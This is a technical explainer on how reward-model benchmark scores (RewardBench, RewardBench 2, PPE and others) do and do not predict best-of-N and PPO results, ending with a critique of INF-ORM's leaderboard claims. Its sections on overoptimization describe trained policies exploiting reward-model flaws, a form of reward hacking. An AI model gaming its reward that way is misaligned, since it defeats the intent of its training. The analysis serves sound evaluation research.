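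The reward models ranged from very bad to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 reward models. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.92 across all 17, but falls to 0.66 without the three lowest-scoring models. The headline score is therefore better for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing between decent ones.

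The policy also affects the result. Malik and colleagues tried stronger language models, but most of the 16 answers were correct, so it mattered little which one the reward model picked. They used a weaker policy whose answers varied more. The 0.87 may not hold for a stronger policy.

### Which domains predicted which tasks

Of the six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the best-of-16 results. Mathematics scores predicted results on the two mathematics tests and on code especially well. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict from any domain, but they were also less closely related to results on the other tests.

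Focus and Ties had lower correlations. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills in those domains, so a low correlation doesn't show that a weakness there is harmless.

The same gap is more serious for Safety. None of the seven tests checks whether a policy refuses dangerous requests. A reward model that scored burglary instructions above a refusal could do well on all of them, so the 0.87 is no evidence that a low Safety score can be ignored.

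### PPO results and the headline score

Malik and colleagues then used the 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The last column of the table gives the trained policies' average score on nine tests. The untrained policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
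| The same, but with very low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy. The three Llama-based models had the best benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet policies trained with them improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three in the second row.

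A reward model that scores higher in every domain doesn't always produce a better policy. One Tülu-based reward model with different training prompts beat the lowest scorer in the first row in all six domains, by margins from 5.6 points (Factuality) to 31.5 points (Focus). But the policy trained with it scored 57.0, lower than the 60.2 scored by the policy trained with the other reward model.

Malik and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, or between their training prompts. The mismatch doesn't have to be large, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's model family, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

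These experiments can't show that a weak domain is harmless in PPO. Each policy's result is itself an average over nine tests, so gains in some areas could hide a loss in another. The researchers also report the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would keep its best score.

### Losses behind a rising policy average

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) published separate results for each test in *R-Align*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on prompts from a public chat site, using several generative reward models in turn. For three of these reward models, the table shows accuracy on the HelpSteer3 set of human preferences and the trained policies' scores on three of the eight tests.

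| Reward model | HelpSteer3 accuracy | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 67.6 | 50.8 | 26.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 64.8 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| GenRM-RLVR-8B | 72.9% | 58.3 | 47.4 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| GenRM-R-Align-8B | 73.1% | 64.2 | 51.5 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

When GenRM-RLVR-8B was the reward model, the policy's average score rose by 3.7 points, but its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell by 9.3. Qwen3-8B had the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, but using it as the reward model lowered the AIME score by only 2.8 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between the two drops is about two problems and could partly be luck. The pattern is still a good reason to test the trained policy in each domain.

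### How selection multiplies errors

A simple calculation shows how a weak domain can do damage. Suppose that half of the policy's answers in one domain are good, and that the reward model scores every bad answer above every good one. Best-of-N then returns a good answer only if all N answers are good:

$$P(\text{good answer}) = 0.5^N$$

The probability is 50% with one answer, 6.25% with four, and 0.0015% with 16. A reward model that scored answers at random would leave it at 50% for any N. Accuracy far below chance is much more dangerous than accuracy near chance because sampling more answers makes the results worse. UltraRM-13b, which scored the refusal higher on only 18% of RewardBench's dangerous requests, comes fairly close to this case.

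High accuracy isn't always enough either. Suppose instead that 1% of the policy's answers contain a flaw that the reward model overrates so much that they score above all others, while it ranks the remaining 99% perfectly. It makes a mistake only when exactly one of two answers has the flaw, which happens in $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2%, of random pairs. Its pairwise accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the N answers has the flaw:

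$$P(\text{flawed answer}) = 1 - 0.99^N$$

| Answers sampled (N) | Chance of returning a flawed answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

Training can have the same effect. For a reward $r$ and a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training. Malik and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$. If flawed answers scored just 0.2 higher than all the others, which scored the same, training to this optimum would multiply the odds of a flawed answer by $e^4$, or about 55. Their share would rise from 1% to 36%.

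Researchers call it overoptimization when the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the policy's answers stalls or falls. A reward model's accuracy is measured on the answers in its test set, but optimization moves the policy towards answers that were rare in that set.

### Equal accuracy, unequal regret

Measuring the damage requires a definition of how much a policy loses by learning from an imperfect reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's answers. Regret compares it with the best and worst values that any policy could reach within a fixed KL distance of the starting policy:

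$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

Regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues, whom Wen and colleagues cite, warn in the title of a 2024 paper that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

Nobody can compute the best reachable policy for a large language model, so Wen and colleagues used a substitute. They optimized one policy with the reward model under test and another, $\pi^*$, directly with the true scores. They then calculated how much of the possible gain the first one achieved:

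$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

If true quality starts at 2.0 and rises to 3.0 after training on the true scores but only to 2.6 after training on the reward model's scores (invented figures), the policy trained on the reward model's scores has achieved 60% of the possible gain.

True scores from people aren't available for every answer, so the researchers trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the source of the true scores and the other nine as the imperfect reward models, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the results moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret.

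Wen and colleagues also calculated the correlations by domain. For each domain, the table shows how well accuracy in that domain predicted the results, and how well accuracy in the most predictive other domain did.

| Domain of the results | Best-of-N: same domain | Best-of-N: best other domain | PPO: same domain | PPO: best other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (Chat Hard) | 0.35 | 0.61 (Safety) |
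| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.66 (Safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (Safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (Safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (Safety) |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.34 (Chat Hard) | 0.15 | 0.31 (Safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (Chat Hard) | 0.53 | 0.52 (Chat Hard) |

In best-of-N sampling, mathematics is the clearest case for domain scores, because accuracy in mathematics predicted the results there far better than accuracy in any other domain. In PPO, however, accuracy in mathematics barely predicted the policy's performance in mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO, because every update changes the same policy.

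The reward models in this experiment differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong, and random label errors tend to weaken every domain together. This probably explains why Safety accuracy could predict Chat results. A reward model with one bad domain and several good ones might behave differently.

Random errors are also the mild case. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. On average, only a share $d$ of an answer's apparent advantage is then real. That share depends on the pairwise accuracy $A$:

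$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

About 90% of the apparent gain is real at 90% accuracy, half at 75%, and about a tenth at 60%. Under this model, stronger selection still improves the answers, but by less than the increase in scores.

Wen and colleagues found that this pattern didn't always hold. With one source of true scores, quality hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect reward models, although their accuracy was similar. Systematic errors, like the overrated flaw in the example above, would produce such a decline.

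### When the scores are too close together

A reward model can also fail a policy without ranking anything wrongly. Razin and colleagues studied reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers that a policy is likely to write. For two independent answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, it equals

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

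Algorithms such as PPO make an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's average and less likely when it scores below. The change is larger when the score is further from that average. If every likely answer scores between 0.50 and 0.51, the policy barely changes.

Razin and colleagues showed that, for language models, low reward variance also limits how fast the updates can change, so small updates can't quickly grow and speed up training. Other things being equal, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

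Researchers tested the theory by training a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. A strong existing reward model supplied the true scores. They made one of the test reward models by moving these scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
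|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, moved closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and including the artificial, perfectly accurate one helps make the correlation with accuracy negative. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, because policies trained on imperfect scores stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

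Reward variance could also determine how much damage a weak domain does. If a reward model spreads its scores widely in chat and narrowly in code, training on a mixture of prompts will mainly change how the policy chats. An inaccurate domain with widely spread scores is therefore a bigger threat than an equally inaccurate one with closely grouped scores. The spread doesn't matter in best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

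### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons. The accuracy of the two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, and both produced steadily rising rewards when used to train the same policy. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

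The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasons for its choices with reference reasons. In one illustration, a reward model correctly picks the kinder reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on such choices can learn to write bullet points instead of kinder replies.

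Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reasons also matched. On HelpSteer3, this stricter score correlated at 0.95 with the trained policies' average results, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.37.

The contrast depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. The paper gives policy results for six others, and for those six the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81. Adding a seventh policy with an average of about 54.8 reproduces both published figures. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied only from 73% to 76%, which is too narrow a range to test fairly how useful accuracy is. Checking the reasons did catch the one serious failure that accuracy missed, which is a good reason to do it, but 0.95 is probably too high for other reward models.

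### Picking the best of several answers

A domain that looks slightly weak on pairs can look much weaker when the reward model has to pick the best of several answers. In *RMGAP*, which tests whether reward models can match an answer's style to the request, the best models got about 70% of pairs right but picked the best of four answers only 49% of the time. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the gap between Chat and Reasoning grew from 7 points on pairs to 14 on sets of four. The four answers were fixed in advance, so these results don't measure the effect on a real policy.

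*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) tests instruction following, the weakest domain for all 21 leading models on RewardBench 2. For each instruction, a judge ranks about seven answers written by the same language model. Human annotators had checked each answer against every constraint in the instruction, except constraints that a program could check. The researchers scored the judge's rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

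Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, reached only 0.13, and no dedicated reward model reached 0.2. The general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.51. Giving a language model a checklist of the constraints often helped, and it raised the open model GLM-4.6 from 0.27 to 0.42.

To test whether these rankings matter in practice, the researchers collected 300 new instructions from a chat service and eight answers to each. Fifteen judges picked the best answers. Scores on the new benchmark predicted the quality of those picks better than scores on earlier instruction-following benchmarks, including the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2. A developer who finds a weak domain may therefore learn more from a specialized test of that domain than from the domain score in a general benchmark.

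Claims that a benchmark predicts how reward models perform in use still need checking. *Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, higher than those of two rival benchmarks. But the comparison covers only six reward models, so a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and neither does.

### Running best-of-N in each domain

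The most direct test is best-of-N selection, in which the reward model chooses among answers from the policy it will be used with. Results conflict on whether pairwise accuracy becomes more useful when the test answers come from that policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that did well on other models' answers but badly on the policy's own were poor at training the policy. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, perhaps because their reward models were all trained on the same pairs and differed only in label errors. Best-of-N selection avoids this question because it measures the quality of the selected answers directly.

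1. Collect prompts for each domain from the expected use, and have the policy write 16 answers to each.
2. Grade every answer without the reward model. A program can check code and many mathematics answers. Other domains need people, or a strong language model with a checklist whose grades people have spot-checked.
3. Score the answers with the reward model and calculate the average grade of its choice for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
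4. Compare that grade with random choice and with the best answer available.

The same 16 answers are enough for every value of N. Sort M answers from the lowest reward score to the highest, and let $q_k$ be the grade of the answer in position $k$. The expected grade of the choice from N of them is

$$Q_N = \sum_{k=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{k-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\, q_k$$

The fraction is the probability that answer $k$ has the highest score among N answers drawn at random from the M. With M = 4 and N = 2, the top-scoring answer wins in three of the six possible draws, the second in two and the third in one.

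As an invented example, suppose that random choice gives a correct answer for 40% of mathematics prompts, the reward model's choice is correct for 55%, and 85% of prompts have at least one correct answer among the 16. The reward model then improves on random choice by 15 percentage points out of a possible 45, or a third.

How the grade changes with N is more informative than any single grade. If the grade rises, the reward model is useful in that domain, even if its benchmark score there is low. If the grade stays flat, the reward model adds nothing, so the developer can skip the extra sampling or use another check. If the grade falls, the reward model is making the answers worse and shouldn't be used to choose them in that domain. If the grade rises and then falls, N may need a limit.

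Passing this test doesn't guarantee good results with PPO, as the Llama-based reward models showed. Before a full training run, a developer can measure the reward variance in each domain from the same 16 scores and then run PPO briefly. The developer can test the policy in every domain at several checkpoints and compare each result with the untrained policy's, which will show whether a weak domain is getting worse while the average improves.

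## Judging a published claim about a reward model

In December 2024, the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard with an overall score of 95.1%. On RewardBench 2, it scores 76.5% overall but only 41.9% in the precise instruction following domain.

### What the three INF-ORM figures support

The developers published the overall score of 95.1% in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran the official test script themselves and listed all four section scores: 96.6% in Chat, 91.0% in Chat Hard, 93.6% in Safety and 99.1% in Reasoning. From these scores, a reader can conclude that the model rarely scores the worse response higher in the kinds of pairs that RewardBench contains.

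INF-ORM's first place is weak evidence that it is the most accurate model. The runner-up, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 94.3%, only 0.8 points lower. If the two models' errors were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.3 points. INF-ORM is also a merge of two earlier versions, which scored 94.3% and 94.4% on the same benchmark, and publishing the best of three versions biases the score slightly upward.

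According to Hugging Face's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, Nvidia's model performed best overall, but the claim covers only RewardBench as of 1 October 2024 and the models in an accompanying table. The model led Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by 0.3 points overall but trailed it by 5.7 in Chat Hard. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer looks more elaborate, Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47.8%, below chance.

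RewardBench 2 has harder prompts and three rejected answers for most of them, so INF-ORM's drop from 95.1% to 76.5% doesn't mean the first figure was false. INF-ORM ties for ninth among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. A reader who knew only the 76.5% couldn't rule out any score, even 0%, in any one domain, because the other five could average about 92%.

INF-ORM picked the right answer for 67 of 160 prompts, or 41.9%. The 95% interval runs from about 35% to 50%, so the model does better than the 25% expected from guessing, but its score is less than a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect. A model with the same ability would score roughly 66% to 75% when choosing between two answers, depending on how closely the three comparisons in each prompt are related.

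INF-ORM's 41.9% is also fairly ordinary for this domain, where it is joint 15th of 21 models, level with Claude Opus 4. The domain covers only single-turn requests with constraints that a program can check. IF-RewardBench, by Wen and colleagues, also covers conversations, system prompts and constraints on style. People reached a rank correlation of 0.755 on that benchmark, while every dedicated reward model tested scored below 0.2. The 41.9% is a good reason to test INF-ORM on the instructions a product will receive, but it can't replace that test.

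### Higher RewardBench scores, mixed results elsewhere

Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks while developing Skywork-Reward-V2. Models that scored higher on RewardBench generally tended to score higher on the newer benchmarks too. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on the newer benchmarks improved for some models and stayed level or fell for others.

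Of the 20 models with the highest RewardBench scores, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so they are closer to variations on one attempt than to 16 independent successes. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, scores higher than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 on RewardBench (95.0% to 94.3%) but slightly lower on average across the six other test sets in the main results (67.0% to 67.4%).

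The same results also partly support RewardBench. For the eight earlier open reward models in the main table, the correlation between the RewardBench score and the average score on the other six benchmarks is about 0.90. These eight were among the strongest available, so the correlation may be weaker across all 31 models. The scores disagree most clearly when comparing different types of model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, scores only 84.2% on RewardBench but averages 68.5% on the other six, higher than seven of the eight reward models.

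### An average of seven averages

Liu and colleagues warn against relying on a single benchmark, and they summarize each model by its average score over seven benchmarks, including RewardBench. Leaving out RewardBench changes how the models rank.

| Model | RewardBench | Average of all seven | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 71.6% | 67.8% |
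| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0% | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2% | 70.9% | 68.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 70.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

INF-ORM stays first in this group, but Skywork's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, moves from fifth to second. It had ranked behind three much larger models because of the benchmark that Liu and colleagues criticize as a weak guide to quality.

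The seven scores also aren't on one scale. Guessing gets 50% on RewardBench but only about 21% on RewardBench 2. Most of the seven scores are themselves averages over domains or levels of difficulty, so one weak domain barely lowers the overall average. Precise instruction following makes up a sixth of the RewardBench 2 score and therefore 1/42 of the seven-benchmark average. If INF-ORM had failed all 160 prompts in that domain, its average would have fallen from 73.8% to 72.8%, still higher than the average of any other earlier open reward model in the main table.

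An average over benchmarks can reasonably support the claim that a model does well on many kinds of test. The evidence for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is stronger because it beats every earlier open reward model in the table on each of the seven benchmarks, so its average would be higher than theirs however the benchmarks were weighted.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations: two scores kept apart

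Two of the seven scores come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced this benchmark, which measures a reward model's agreement with human preferences separately from its ability to recognize correct answers.

The preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The votes cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, that the reward model matches.

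For the correctness part, the researchers took questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. They had a language model answer each question 32 times and graded the answers using that test's own checking method. They generally dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs of answers per question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same language model. A reward model therefore can't get these pairs right just by recognizing which language model wrote the better answer.

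Liu and colleagues report that INF-ORM scores 64.2% on preference and 64.4% on correctness. Despite the similar scores, INF-ORM probably has more room to improve on correctness, where the ceiling is close to 100%.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on the preference votes. The best score that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 was 68.3%, which seemed like it might be close to the maximum. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M has since reached 79.8%. Either the maximum is well above 68% or the model's training data contained information about these votes.

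Frick and colleagues also checked which scores predicted the results of training. They used nine reward models to choose between answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices with direct preference optimization, and collected 12,190 votes on the trained copies. The copy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward was rated 1204, compared with 1173 for the one trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and 1178 for the untrained model. Yet *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* lists InternLM2-7B-Reward at 87.6% on RewardBench and the Skywork model at 93.8%. Across the nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with lower-rated copies.

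Accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings better than the correctness scores did. It predicted them best when the researchers summarized each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. This is some of the most direct evidence for reporting the weakest domain, but it comes from only nine reward models and one training method. The researchers also compared many combinations of measure and category, and the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true relationship.

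### Overlap with the training data

A high score means less if the reward model was trained on the test data. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, by natolambert, one of RewardBench's makers, describes how this happened by accident. Several top models had trained on Skywork's collection of 80,000 preference pairs. A search for shared sequences of at least seven words found 673 matches between the collection's prompts and RewardBench's.

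Of the 673 matches, 530 were in the Reasoning section, with 233 in mathematics and 297 in code. Chat had 37, Chat Hard 41 and Safety 65. These counts may include some prompts more than once, because the search handled each source in the Skywork collection separately. If no prompt was counted twice, the matches covered about half of the mathematics pairs and 30% of the code pairs.

The overlap seems to have been accidental. The overlapping prompts came from a dataset that Llama 3.1 405B generated from an empty chat template. Natolambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the RewardBench prompts and that Llama then reproduced them. A developer can therefore contaminate a reward model by training it on data that looks new.

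The original leaderboard on Hugging Face now has a warning that many of its top models were trained on contaminated data. Its maintainers have also frozen it, so a claim that a model ranks first refers to a list closed to new entries. An asterisk marks scores the maintainers haven't verified.

Knowing that a model's training data was contaminated isn't enough to determine how much too high its score is. After Skywork removed the matching prompts and retrained its 27-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench score rose from 93.8% to 94.3%, and the Reasoning score rose from 96.1% to 98.1%. The overlap may have helped very little, or other changes in training may have hidden its effect. Training data can also share prompts with a benchmark without sharing the answers.

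INF-ORM's developers started from the cleaned Skywork data, which leaves out the known matches with the test prompts. The cleaning didn't affect the training data of INF-ORM's base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which may also include some of the test prompts if natolambert is right about Meta's training data.

When developers don't release their training data, outsiders have to look for indirect signs of what it contains. In July 2025, zhilin123 tried this on Skywork-Reward-V2 in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. The knowledge questions in the JudgeBench benchmark end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Removing that instruction and the repeated letters shouldn't change which answer is correct.

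| Reward model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

All the models did worse, so the change probably made the pairs harder in general. But the 40M model's score fell more than twice as much as the others and ended up below that of the version trained on less data. This suggests the 40M model had learned something specific to the format of JudgeBench. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the test has only 154 pairs and zhilin123 calls the design imperfect, but it makes the 40M model's lead over the standard version less convincing on this benchmark.

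### Saturated averages

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can hardly separate them. RewardBench is saturated. The 40M model scores 97.8%, which leaves only about two points to gain, and some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmark.

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, leaves more room for improvement, and a Stanford database of its results marks it as not saturated. The highest score in Liu and colleagues' 2025 results was 86.5%. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that collects published results, later listed a best accuracy of 92.1% without naming the model. Such lists can be incomplete. The same page gives 57.5% as the best result in precise instruction following, although Liu and colleagues had already reported 67.8%.

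An overall score of 92.1% across six equally weighted domains is consistent with an accuracy as low as 53% in one of them. On RewardBench 2, the 40M model has nearly perfect scores in Focus (99.2%) and Safety (97.3%) but fails on about a third of the precise instruction following prompts. Saturation is therefore best judged domain by domain, because the average can be high while accuracy in one domain is still low.

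### Missing subsets and copying errors

Two scores on the same benchmark may cover different prompts. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models written guidance on how to judge answers and tested them on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain. Questions in Ties have several correct answers, and the judges had to pick one. With the guidance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 86.8% over the other five domains.

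That is slightly higher than the 86.5% of Skywork's 40M model, but the 86.5% includes Ties, one of that model's weaker domains. Over the same five domains, the Skywork model averages 87.1%. Dropping Ties can also reverse the order of two reward models. INF-ORM leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B by 76.5% to 75.5% when Ties is included, but trails it by 74.5% to 77.1% when Ties is left out.

Yue and colleagues used 100 prompts from each domain to develop the guidance and tested on the rest. This keeps the test prompts separate but leaves only 60 for precise instruction following. Their judges also got practice on labeled examples from the same benchmark, and INF-ORM did not. The result is good evidence that guidance helps a judge on this kind of task, but much weaker evidence about whether that judge is better than a reward model tested without such practice.

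Copying errors are common enough to check for. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* swaps the sizes of RewardBench's Safety and Reasoning sections, listing 1,431 pairs for Safety and 740 for Reasoning. It also lists 350 pairs for Chat instead of 358. The published overall scores are unaffected because they weight the four sections equally, but using those sizes to calculate a per-prompt average for the paper's best model would give 86.8% instead of 85.8%.

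Recalculating an average can expose a wrong score as well as a wrong size. Yue and colleagues list one system at 89.89% in precise instruction following, which would be by far the best result in their table. The system's printed average is 75.35%. If its other four scores are correct, the instruction-following score would have to be 58.89% to produce that average, so two digits of the printed score are probably wrong. The text around a table can also contain errors. Liu and colleagues describe a 36-point gap between INF-ORM's Normal and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, but their figures, 80.0% and 54.0%, give a gap of 26 points.

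The averaging method can also change which model ranks higher. Liu and colleagues weight JudgeBench's four domains equally, and the 40M model trails OpenAI's o3-mini (high) by 83.4% to 86.2%. When zhilin123 uses the benchmark's official per-prompt average, the 40M model leads by 82% to 80.9%.

### A reporting table for INF-ORM

The table below gives the information needed to judge INF-ORM's results. In the overlap column, the entry for RewardBench counts the matches natolambert found in the original Skywork data. The cleaned version of the data leaves these matches out. The entry for RewardBench 2 is a judgment based on where the prompts came from.

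| Domain | Prompts | Accuracy | Chance level | Ceiling | Overlap with preference training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | | | | | |
| Chat | 358 | 96.6% | 50% | Not measured | 37 matches, removed |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 91.0% | 50% | Not measured | 41 matches, removed |
| Safety | 740 | 93.6% | 50% | Not measured | 65 matches, removed |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 99.1% | 50% | Probably near 100% | 530 matches, removed |
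| **RewardBench 2** | | | | | |
| Factuality | 475 | 74.1% | 25% | Unknown: two language models set the labels | Unlikely: unreleased prompts |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 41.9% | 25% | Probably near 100%: programs checked the answers | Unlikely: unreleased prompts |
| Mathematics | 183 | 69.9% | 25% | Probably near 100%: people checked every prompt | Unlikely: unreleased prompts |
| Safety | 450 | 96.4% | 25% | Unknown: labels follow a written policy | Possible: prompts from an existing dataset |
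| Focus | 495 | 90.3% | 25% | Unknown: people checked the method, not every answer | Unlikely: unreleased prompts |
| Ties | 102 | 86.2% (own scoring rule) | Near 0% | Probably near 100%: people checked the answers | Unlikely: written for the benchmark |

Precise instruction following and mathematics appear to have the most room for improvement. Factuality has a similar score to mathematics, but some of its errors may come from the labels. INF-ORM's 96.4% in RewardBench 2's Safety domain is no evidence that it handles harmless requests properly. Malik and colleagues combined one answer that declines the request with three that comply, so a reward model that always favored refusals would do very well.

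Few published claims come with all six columns. When one is missing, these questions help to fill the gap:

- **Domain:** Are scores for each domain available anywhere, such as in an appendix or the benchmark's results files? If not, how low could one domain be, given the overall score and the weights?
- **Prompts:** Did the test include every domain and every prompt? How many prompts remain in the smallest domain?
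- **Accuracy:** Who ran the test, and does the average match the domain scores? Did the developers use the same benchmark to choose between versions of the model?
- **Chance level:** How many answers did the reward model choose from? Does any domain have its own scoring rule?
- **Ceiling:** Did a program, a person or a language model decide which answer was better? If people voted, how many voted on each pair, and how often did they agree?
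- **Overlap:** Can outsiders inspect the training data, and which version did the developers use? Did anyone check for paraphrased prompts as well as exact matches, and could the base model have seen the test?
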